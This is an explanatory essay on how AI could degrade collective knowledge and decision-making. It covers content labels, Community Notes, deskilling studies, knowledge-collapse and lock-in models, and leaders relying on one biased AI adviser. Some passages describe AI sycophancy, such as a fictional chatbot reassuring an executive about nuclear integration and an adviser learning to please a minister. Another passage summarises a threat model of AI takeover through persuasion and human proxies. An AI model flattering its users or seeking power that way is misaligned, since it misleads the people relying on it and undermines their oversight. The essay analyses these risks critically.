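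The effect of labelling AI-generated content seems to depend on what is labelled. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which labels did not make AI-written political messages less persuasive. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that labels did help when the content was fabricated video of Joe Biden appearing to say, for example, that politicians sometimes have to lie to get elected. The difference makes sense because viewers learn from a label on a fabricated speech that the speech never happened, whereas readers learn from a label on an argument only that AI wrote it, and the argument may still be right.

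Neither kind of label helps when someone calls a genuine clip fake. A fact-checker then has to say publicly that the clip is real. In a further experiment by the researchers who first measured the liar's dividend, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. That is the most encouraging result on the third step, but it depends on the fact-checker responding in time and being accepted by both sides.

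### Notes that opposing camps accept

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is meant to provide such a checker without appointing anyone. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

A simple majority vote wouldn't achieve this. Suppose 800 raters belong to a blue camp and 200 to a red camp. One note attacks a red politician, and 90 percent of the blue raters but only 10 percent of the red raters find it helpful. A second note corrects a date, and 60 percent of each camp finds it helpful. The first note would win the vote, because 74 percent of all raters find it helpful, compared with 60 percent for the second.

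X's method doesn't ask anyone which camp they belong to. It looks for the numbers that best explain all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar leanings. The last term accounts for any approval a note gets because it suits one camp, and the system scores the note on the helpfulness that remains. Here the first note would get a strong blue leaning and a helpfulness based on roughly the average of the two camps, 50 percent. The second has no leaning and keeps its 60 percent, so it ranks higher. To get a false note accepted, a swarm would have to build convincing histories in both camps.

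The main weakness of notes is that they arrive late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people reposted a post about 46 percent less once it had a note, but only about 12 percent less over the post's whole life, because most of the sharing came before the note. Many proposed notes never appear, and on the most divisive subjects the two camps may not agree on any.

AI could help get notes published faster. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) reports that the first notes written by bots had appeared on X in the preceding months, subject to the same human approval. It roughly estimates that a good AI note costs between 1 and 10 cents per post, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. It also describes extending the system to the entire internet and using AI to predict which notes people across the spectrum would find helpful, so that notes could go live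 before the ratings arrive. The predictions would need constant comparison with real ratings, because otherwise readers would get an AI's guess about what they agree on.

### Tracing claims and keeping score

Forethought also sketches tools for people who want to check something themselves. One would split a document into separate claims, trace each one through its citations to the original data, and show where ten articles all rest on the same source. Sourbut considers this clerical work the bulk of the practical task. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, an essay on the same idea, argues that AI makes this work easier because the records of origin and authorship no longer have to follow one precise format.

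If an AI judges each link correctly 95 percent of the time, it will judge all six links in a chain correctly only about 74 percent of the time. The tool would therefore be most useful if it showed the links and let a person check the doubtful one.

A second tool would track how reliable public figures are. It would collect a person's past statements, compare factual claims with primary sources and predictions with events, and report how often the person was right on each subject. Forethought estimates that this would cost from cents to hundreds of dollars per person. If many people used the results, a mining company with a record of false denials would gain less from its next denial, even when nobody had time to check it. This would weaken the motive to lie, which detection tools don't address.

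People will try to game such a score by deleting old mistakes or saying only safe things. Those with bad records will attack the tool, sue its makers or set up a rival that rates them more favorably. Someone could also take control of the tool. The hardest problem is that few people will seek it out. Forethought suggests building it into platforms people already use, or giving it first to journalists and other experts whose work reaches everyone else.

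Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) gives a reason to begin early. If people's information becomes bad enough, they may no longer have the judgement to switch to better sources. Trust also takes years to earn, and is easier to earn before anyone knows which side a method will favour. The families below the dam could have agreed on an engineer before there was a leak to argue about, but once Tomas had posted his video, each side knew which answer it wanted from her.

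## People hand their thinking to AI and lose the ability to check it

The engineer below the dam knew how to examine a video but didn't have time to examine them all. In the fourth story, also invented, nobody has that kind of knowledge any more. A country's hospitals treat newborns with an antibiotic that cures dangerous infections but can cause deafness if the dose is too high.

1. Delegation saves effort. Hospital pharmacists used to work out each baby's dose from its weight, age and kidney function. An AI assistant now does this in a second and makes fewer mistakes than they did.
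2. Skills fade. After ten years, few of the older pharmacists could still work out a dose, and the younger ones never learned.
3. Fewer people add original knowledge to the public store. Pharmacists who met a puzzling case used to write it up for a national bulletin. Now they ask the assistant, and the bulletin closes for lack of articles.
4. Models learn from one another's output and from people they have influenced. Rival companies train new assistants on notes that older assistants drafted, and on ratings from pharmacists who learned the job from an assistant. An early model overestimated how quickly premature babies clear the drug from their blood, and its successors all pick up the mistake.
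5. Shared errors become invisible. A doctor notices that many of these babies can't hear, and her hospital asks three different assistants to check the dose. All three confirm it, so she starts looking for a virus.

Relying on the assistant was sensible in the first year, when pharmacists could still catch its mistakes. People in the country can still notice a problem, but they can't correct the error because everyone who might have found it now asks an assistant.

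### "Slopworld 2035"

The assistant in this story is good at its job, but "Slopworld 2035", a 2025 short story with a long commentary by the blogger titotal, has a worse AI and a worse ending. A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces almost all the architects with a chatbot. A property developer uses it to design a block of flats. The chatbot agrees to everything he asks for, including grand steps that shut out wheelchair users, and leaves out the boiler room. The tenants suffer when the flats overheat and grow mould, but the developer still makes a profit because the design was so cheap.

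Companies then do the same to medicine, teaching and science, and dismiss the experts who object as people protecting their jobs. The few experts who remain spend their time fixing the AI's mistakes. In the end, an executive asks a chatbot ten times whether it is wise to connect an AI warning system to the nuclear arsenal. The executive gets detailed reassurance each time, and the warning system then mistakes a cluster of balloons for missiles.

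titotal considers this very unlikely, mainly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would demand regulation long before the end. But the story needs much less from AI than most disaster scenarios do. The AI only has to be good enough to fool people, and making it friendly doesn't help if it is incompetent. The commentary also collects real cases. Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot made up. titotal's partner, a freelance translator, receives machine translations to "proofread" at a lower rate, although correcting them takes nearly as long as translating from scratch. In her case the pay for a skill fell before the machine could replace it, which gives young people a reason not to learn it.

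Later progress has weakened some of the story's assumptions. The story assumes that AI improves only slowly outside a few areas with plentiful data, and titotal pointed out that language models were still failing at olympiad mathematics. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The story also assumes that the number of AI users levels off, but the number of weekly ChatGPT users grew by more than half between April and October 2025. titotal's observation that people overrate AI most in the fields they know least has held up better. Real success may make this worse, because people who trust an assistant for winning medals in mathematics will also trust it on town planning or military strategy.

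### Do professionals lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from four clinics in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 percent for patients examined without the software.

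The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Seasonal or other differences between the two periods could still explain part of it. The number of advanced growths found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

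A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before that period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved while the software was on, then returned to roughly their old level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The inexperienced doctors also gained about a year and a half of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

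Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary, especially since doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise a growth in three months. They are more likely to stop looking as hard. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when such software was running, and the Polish researchers suggest that clinicians may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, according to Scientific American.

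These studies are mildly reassuring about how experienced people fare over a few months. They don't cover the second step of the story, which takes ten years and includes pharmacists who never had the skill.

### Learning with AI

Students are a better comparison for those younger pharmacists. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but withheld answers, or without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 percent, but that the students who used it later scored 17 percent lower on an exam without AI than those who had practised without it. Students who used the version that gave hints largely avoided this loss.

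*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform in the years after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The paper cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they gave up sooner and did worse.

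Other trials found that AI helped students learn. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested 4,768 students in supervised exams, mostly on paper. Instructors wrote down beforehand how they would use AI in each course and why they expected it to help. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils preparing for school science exams averaged 13.95 marks with an AI tutor and 11.39 with their usual revision. Almost a third dropped out before the final test, more of them from the usual-revision group, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

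The evidence is mixed on whether people learn from AI only when it gives hints instead of answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares 14 experiments, describes a case in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an exam taken without AI by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access brought a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. In the university and school science trials, somebody chose the AI in order to teach, whereas a pharmacist with forty prescriptions waiting would use it just to get the dose.

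The study that attracted the most attention is one of the weakest. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from what they had just written. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites this as evidence that ChatGPT changes connections in users' brains. Critics have objected to the small sample, and only 18 people came back for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. The study had also not been peer reviewed when it became famous. A brain does less while a machine writes, and a recording made then can't show lasting damage. The study also found that the ChatGPT users' essays resembled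 one another, which may matter more here.

### Does it matter, if the tool is better?

Some skills are no great loss. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will weaken people's memories. It probably did, but hardly anyone would give up books for a better memory. An expert commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre described one side of the argument about losing skills as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

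In Poland, though, it isn't clear that doctors found more growths with the software than they had before it arrived. Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports that they found growths in 25.3 percent of patients when the software was on. This was better than their rate when it was off, but worse than the 28.4 percent they had managed before they had it. These were different patients, so the gap may be due to chance, and in 20 randomised trials such software raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. But those trials compare examinations with and without the software over the same period. If the same doctors do both, and having the software makes them less careful when it's off, the trials will exaggerate how much it helps.

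A better tool can still produce worse results if people stop checking it. Suppose the assistant in the story gets 3 percent of doses wrong and the pharmacists catch 70 percent of its mistakes, so 0.9 percent of babies receive a wrong dose. A new version gets only 1 percent wrong, but by then the pharmacists catch nothing, so 1 percent of babies receive a wrong dose. A third version that got 0.5 percent wrong would be safer with no checking than the first version was with pharmacists checking it. These numbers are invented, but they show that losing the skill is acceptable if the tool improves fast enough to make up for the lost checking.

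The average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. When a hundred pharmacists each make their own mistakes, some hospitals have worse results than others, and somebody may ask why. That comparison isn't possible if every hospital makes the same mistake. The expert at the Science Media Centre, arguing for the other side, made the similar point that a biased AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

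In some subjects, nobody can tell whether the tool is better. Hearing tests will eventually show that something is wrong with the babies, but a society that has accepted a bad argument about what it owes to future generations has no test that will reveal the mistake.

### Knowledge collapse

The third step is about knowledge that people produce for one another. Acemoglu and colleagues, who are economists, built a model in which this knowledge can disappear even though everyone behaves sensibly. A good decision in the model needs both general knowledge, such as how a drug works, and particular knowledge, such as how ill this patient is. Each generation goes through four stages:

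1. A person inherits the public stock of general knowledge and decides how hard to study her own case.
2. Her effort teaches her about the case. It also produces a little general knowledge that everyone can share, but since she gains almost nothing from that part, she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.
3. An AI gives her advice about her case. She knows the advice is coming, and the more accurate it is, the less she studies.
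4. The community adds everyone's contributions to the public stock, and part of the stock goes out of date as the world changes.

The last stage follows this formula:

next stock = 1 / (change in the world + 1 / (current stock + new contributions))

If the change in the world is 0.1 and each generation contributes 5 units, a stock of knowledge of 5 stays at 5. If AI advice halves the contributions to 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3 in the next generation and would level off near 3.9 if contributions stayed at 2.5. But in the model, people study even less as the stock shrinks, because knowing the patient well is less useful when nobody understands the drug, and so the stock falls further.

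Whether the fall ever stops depends on how strongly effort responds to rewards, which economists call its elasticity. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of knowledge shrinks as AI gets more accurate but doesn't disappear. If it is above 4, a community recovers only if it starts with more knowledge than a certain tipping point, and otherwise it eventually loses everything. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy a community loses all its knowledge however much it starts with.

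An elasticity of 4 means people cut their effort by about a third when the reward for it falls by a tenth. That seems high for most professions, because people also study out of curiosity or because an examiner requires it. Acemoglu and colleagues say that compulsory years of medical training make effort less elastic. Nobody has measured this elasticity, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* treats that as one of the model's main weaknesses.

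The worst result, in which people end up no better off than if they knew nothing, also depends on the assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. But a baby benefits from the right dose even if nobody can explain why it is right. The basic version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, though AI already helps scientists design proteins. In a version where AI produces some general knowledge itself, the worst outcome is that a small amount of general knowledge remains instead of none.

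Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who arrive and leave together. Real communities have older members who still know how things work and can teach the young, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's main stability results. In the story, a retired pharmacist might have spotted the error in an afternoon. But older people can pass on their knowledge only if younger people have a reason to learn it.

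There is some evidence that people have started to share less knowledge publicly. Sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has dropped by 25 percent, according to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. A programmer who has fixed a rare fault already has a working program, so writing up the solution mostly helps strangers. Many of the missing questions may have been repeats, though, so new knowledge may have fallen by less than 25 percent.

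### Lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the fourth step, in which AI and people learn from each other. In the model, many people and one AI estimate the same quantity, such as how fast babies clear the drug. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI collects everyone's current estimate and how confident they are, then announces a combined estimate. Each person then moves their own estimate towards the AI's. They go wrong by treating the AI as an independent source when its estimate is partly based on theirs.

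Suppose 100 people and the AI are all fairly sceptical. The AI counts each person's stated confidence at a fifth of its face value, but because it adds up 100 opinions, it still becomes 20 times as confident as any one person. The people then count the AI's confidence at a fifth, so they become four times as confident as they were at the start. No new evidence has arrived, and the next round multiplies their confidence again. Soon a new measurement makes almost no difference to what they believe, and the group is stuck with whatever errors its earliest measurements contained.

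The general condition for lock-in is:

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

The group reaches the truth if the value is 1 or below, but is certain to settle on a wrong answer if it is above 1. With 100 people, the value exceeds 1 if everyone counts the others' confidence at slightly more than a tenth of its face value.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any answer except the exact truth as wrong, so the group could settle on one that is nearly right. The condition also becomes very easy to meet with millions of users only if the AI's trust in each user stays constant as the number of users grows. If the AI averaged their opinions, lock-in would occur only when people trusted the AI more than themselves. People who have lost a skill have good reason to trust the AI more, so the second step of the story makes the fourth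 more likely.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their views, and on every topic they converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because language models may be easier to sway.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the same loop in 837,989 real conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. The trend turned downwards after each of three switches to a newer model version, as expected if models learn from users and then influence them. But over the whole period, variety rose among GPT-3.5 users and fell among GPT-4 users. Among the heaviest users, the effect of new versions was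 statistically significant on only two of six measures. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and don't yet know why the drops occurred.

Lock-in and knowledge collapse are easy to confuse with model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Model collapse happens when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. Each new model reproduces the common cases but misses some of the rare ones, until the rare ones vanish and the quality falls. This can happen without any change in people, and developers can largely prevent it by keeping plenty of human writing in the training data. Human writing would help less against lock-in, because people may have consulted an AI before writing it. It wouldn't prevent knowledge collapse, because that can happen even when the AI's advice is nearly perfect.

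### Fields without quick feedback

One reader argued, in the discussion of a 2026 Forethought article about AI and human reasoning, that judgement may be hardest to replace in the subjects where AI improves most slowly. According to the reader, AI is speeding up fields with quick, easy feedback, such as mathematics and programming, but has done little for philosophy, long-term strategy or even economics. A computer can't mark a thirty-year plan the way it can mark a program. Users' ratings also give AI quick feedback on manipulating people, so its ability to seem right may improve much faster than its accuracy.

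The reader once thought it reasonable to hope that a model could learn to reason as people do and then improve steadily in every subject, an approach associated with Paul Christiano. Today's AI is faster than people and knows more than any of them. Yet the reader still couldn't trust its opinion on whether a paper from an unfamiliar field reached reasonable conclusions, and saw almost no improvement in this.

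Others in the discussion were more hopeful. AI can carry a finding from one group of specialists to another that needs it, which is useful even if its own judgement is mediocre. Another commenter expected general reasoning to improve as models get better at metacognition, or noticing when their own thinking has gone wrong, and said that people are already trying several ways to achieve this. Oliver Sourbut's view that checking claims is mostly clerical work is another reason for hope, because tracing a claim to its source doesn't require wisdom. The first reader's remaining hope was that current methods will stall outside mathematics and programming, so that developers have to find new ones that produce good reasoning in every field.

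The claim that these fields lag rests mostly on impressions like this reader's. It is hard to test because good answers in these fields are hard to recognise, which also makes the fields hard to train on. If an AI produced a brilliant answer to an old question in ethics, most people couldn't distinguish it from a merely clever one. That is a reason to keep practising judging such answers, even if the reader is wrong about the lag.

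### Practising, and answering first

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to keep a skill. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, and they did worse in those. They may have lacked a way to find out what they had missed. A clinic could let the software run silently on some days and show the doctor afterwards what she overlooked. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

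A country also doesn't need every pharmacist to keep the skill. Two hundred who work out doses by hand, take a test every year and have the authority to challenge the assistant might be enough. Somebody would have to keep paying them through long periods when the assistant was right and they seemed a waste of money.

Designers could also have tools ask users for their own answer before showing the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues mention it as something to study. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI with these designs than when they were simply shown its reasons. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that uses user approval to train its AI or sell its product will be tempted to leave them out. Busy people may also type anything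 to get past the question.

Recorded first answers would also show what people believed before the AI influenced them on that question, information the AI in the lock-in model lacks. Developers who trained on first answers and ignored later ones would count much less of the AI's own influence as new evidence. Hospitals could use the same records to see whether their pharmacists were getting worse.

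### Different models and paid contributors

If three AI assistants each get 5 percent of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on the same question about once in 8,000. If they were trained on the same data, they could all be wrong as often as once in 20. Having several AI companies is therefore not enough, and a regulator would have to test how often their models make the same mistakes. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues reach a related result in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their theoretical model, systems that each learn from one locality or topic reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one question. In the same model, a system that updates too quickly on people's beliefs can't be relied on to help, however its developers weight the training data.

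The knowledge-collapse model suggests a harsher policy. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary ban on AI agents until public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on how accurate their advice may be. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls this politically infeasible. It would also give today's patients worse advice than doctors could have given them, to prevent an effect that nobody has measured. The cap would also be hard to set. In the version of the model where collapse is possible and people share knowledge very widely, the best level of accuracy is more than four-fifths of the level at which collapse becomes inevitable, so a small miscalculation could cause collapse.

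Better sharing has no such drawback, because it always makes people better off in the model. Paying for original knowledge would help as well, since people contribute too little when strangers get most of the benefit. A health service could run a fund that pays the pharmacist for her report on a puzzling case, and AI companies could contribute to it because their products depend on such reports. The payments would have to go to new observations, because paying by the page would encourage people to submit AI-written text.

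### Testing judgement

In fields without quick feedback, developers could start by asking models for forecasts and marking them five years later, or by training a model only on old text and testing how well it judges scientific disputes that later evidence settled. They could also plant a subtle flaw in a good philosophical argument and check whether the model finds it, or give the model equally polished arguments for opposite conclusions and see whether it praises both. People could take most of the same tests, which would show whether practising with AI makes their judgement better or worse.

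Companies might train their models to pass these tests without improving the models' judgement, as titotal suspects they have done with existing exams. Keeping some questions secret would reduce this. The tests also need people who can write the questions and recognise good answers, and the people best able to do that learned to judge arguments before they had AI assistants.

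## Leaders come to depend on biased AI advice

In the fourth story, a whole profession lost a skill. In the fifth, also invented, only about forty people have to make a mistake. They are the ministers, regulators and company heads who run a cold country's electricity supply. They have to decide whether to demolish its old gas power stations, which now run only when the wind drops.

1. The leaders all adopt the same AI adviser. It is quick and well-read, and its advice in the first year is excellent.
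2. The adviser filters what reaches them. Each leader used to receive thirty reports a week and now reads one page a day, which the adviser writes from those reports.
3. Human dissenters look slow and ill-informed. Ingrid, a grid engineer, spends three weeks on a memo arguing that the country still needs the stations. Within a minute the adviser finds two small mistakes in it and lists sixty studies on the other side.
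4. A bias shapes every option. The adviser expects a long, windless freeze once in a hundred years, but the true figure is once in twenty. It offers three plans, and all three demolish the stations.
5. The leaders grow certain. They consult one another and find that everyone agrees, because everyone has asked the adviser. The stations come down, and four winters later the power fails for nine days.

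Polls had shown all along that most of the public wanted to keep the stations. People in this country could still notice problems and share evidence, but they couldn't correct the few dozen people who made the decision.

The bias could be accidental if the developer trained the adviser mostly on weather records from three mild decades. It could be flattery if the energy minister had promised to close the stations and the adviser had learned to please her. Or someone could have planted it to help a company that sells undersea power cables. The leaders would read much the same advice in each case.

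### A small audience with a lot of power

A political party struggles to get voters to talk to its chatbot, but the AI adviser's forty users consult it every morning and can act on what they read.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about superintelligence, argues that an AI could take over a country with only modest persuasive skill. It cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, who took over states with human abilities, against the view that power works like an efficient market, in which people notice and resist any new way of grabbing it. In the essay's account, an AI could do the same through human proxies, backing several ambitious people at once and dropping those who got nowhere. It could also wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did.

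It would be hard for an AI to convert a whole population. Even religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and official adoption. But an AI might only need to persuade the head of one AI company, because the company's models write software that runs almost everywhere and nearly a billion people talk to them. The writer expects such leaders to be easier to convince than most people, since those who expect AI to go well are more likely to end up running AI companies, and everyone is biased towards things they helped to create.

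Readers raised several objections:

- Evolution has shaped human minds to persuade one another, but not to do advanced mathematics. AI may therefore become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion.
- Cult leaders rely on drugs, social pressure and physical presence as well as words. Another reader answered that AI can produce voices and video, and can recruit a charismatic person to help.
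- If everyone gets persuasive AI, more people will compete for power and it may end up more evenly spread. The reply was that whoever owns the most expensive machines would stay ahead.
- An AI that still needed people to run the world might have little use for power. One reader asked how the result would differ from a company head imposing his own values. Another answered that the AI could convince everyone that alignment was solved, then hurry the building of robots that could replace them.

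The first objection is weaker than it was, because AI has already out-persuaded expert humans in typed conversations with strangers. But no experiment has tested an AI adviser that a minister has used for five years. The essay's historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are all successes. Most would-be dictators fail, and an AI that backed many of them would have many chances of being caught.

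The electricity story depends on far fewer assumptions than the essay does. The AI adviser in the story doesn't seek power, and it hardly needs to persuade anyone because it writes the list of options leaders choose from.

### AI in cabinets and boardrooms

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards the first step. On 2 September its cabinet approved a system of 32 specialised AI advisers, according to state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). The advisers are to analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects, make recommendations and work with ministers 24 hours a day. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports that the cabinet also approved a procedure for issuing decisions with the system's support. Later that month Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held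 its first meeting with an AI platform, and AI tools shaped the discussion, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

In November the UAE cabinet set a target of using AI agents to support half of all government operations. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes a single secure gateway through which federal bodies will access these agents. One gateway is easier to protect than several, but if it connected them to only one model, that model's bias would reach every ministry. None of these announcements shows how often ministers follow the advice.

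British ministers have been more cautious. *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports that neither the AI minister nor the technology secretary had used a chatbot for ministerial work since taking office in September 2025, though the previous technology secretary had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. Their officials do use AI. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI.

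A minister who never uses a chatbot may still read material that AI has sorted. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British tool that grouped more than 50,000 responses about water reform into themes in about two hours, at a claimed cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work, or about a second and a half per response, so they can't have reread every response.

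Ireland's finance department tells staff not to use AI to generate memos for the government, while the enterprise department lets them use it to support decisions as long as they make their own value judgements, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026). Such rules cover who writes and approves a document, but have less effect on which options its author thought of.

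Companies are also buying this kind of advice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting startup, supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation in its sector might develop. Mantic has also worked for the British government.

### Do experts follow wrong advice?

Some people follow wrong AI advice even in their own field. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

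Officials may be warier of AI advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 that people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been more cautious than usual because they took part soon after a national scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The result also doesn't show how much they would defer to either kind of adviser.

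In 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested the effect of political bias in AI by asking volunteers to act as mayor and divide a city's budget after talking with a language model. The volunteers shifted their spending toward the model's slant, even when it went against their own party. The same year, José Parra-Moyano and colleagues asked more than 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with one another, while others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its predictions were worse. One share over one month is weak evidence about accuracy in general, but the rise in confidence matches the last step of the story.

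Nobody has published a test of how biased AI advice affects serving ministers. Governments already rehearse wars and epidemics, so they could add an AI adviser with a known error to some exercises and count how many teams find the error.

### Why three advisers can count as fewer than two

A careful government might ask three AI advisers instead of one. Suppose each gives the right answer to 800 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on about 512 questions and wrong on about 8, so when all three agree, they will be wrong only about 1.5 percent of the time.

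Now suppose the three advisers learned from the same data, which misleads all of them on the same 100 questions. On the other 900, their mistakes are independent and each is right eight times out of nine. Each adviser gets 800 right, so its individual record looks the same as before.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared training data |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 632 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 101 |
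| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 1.5% | 14% |
| Majority right | 896 | 869 |

The majority vote is only slightly less accurate, but unanimous answers are nine times as likely to be wrong. They are also more common, so the leaders will feel certain more often.

When people average several equally reliable estimates, a standard formula gives the number of independent opinions they really have:

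effective number = advisers / (1 + (advisers − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In the example it is about 0.44, so three advisers count as 1.6 independent ones, and 32 would count as only 2.2.

One person who makes different mistakes from the advisers can therefore be very useful. Suppose Ingrid is right only 70 percent of the time, but her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If she disagrees with their unanimous answer, the chance that it is wrong rises from 14 percent to 27 percent. A minister who thinks the advisers are independent would put the chance below 4 percent and ignore her.

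Human advisers share errors too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account.

### Could AI make leaders wiser?

Leaders already get biased advice from people who want promotion or fear delivering bad news, so AI doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. In Estonia, an AI tool built by a member of the public found a mistake in legislation that was costing the state about €2 million a month in gambling taxes. Stokel-Walker reports that the prime minister has since suggested that parliament use AI to check its bills.

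The best evidence that AI could improve high-level judgement comes from forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a public record of AI accuracy, and said that humans were still ahead. In its spring tournament, ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, where 0 would be a tie, up from −20 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus notes that the remaining gap could be due to chance, although nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

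In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

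The claim of parity has critics. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those predictions to compare superforecasters with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters on some questions receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. None of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat that price. Equal scores on those questions may partly reflect that humans and AI systems both stayed close to the market price.

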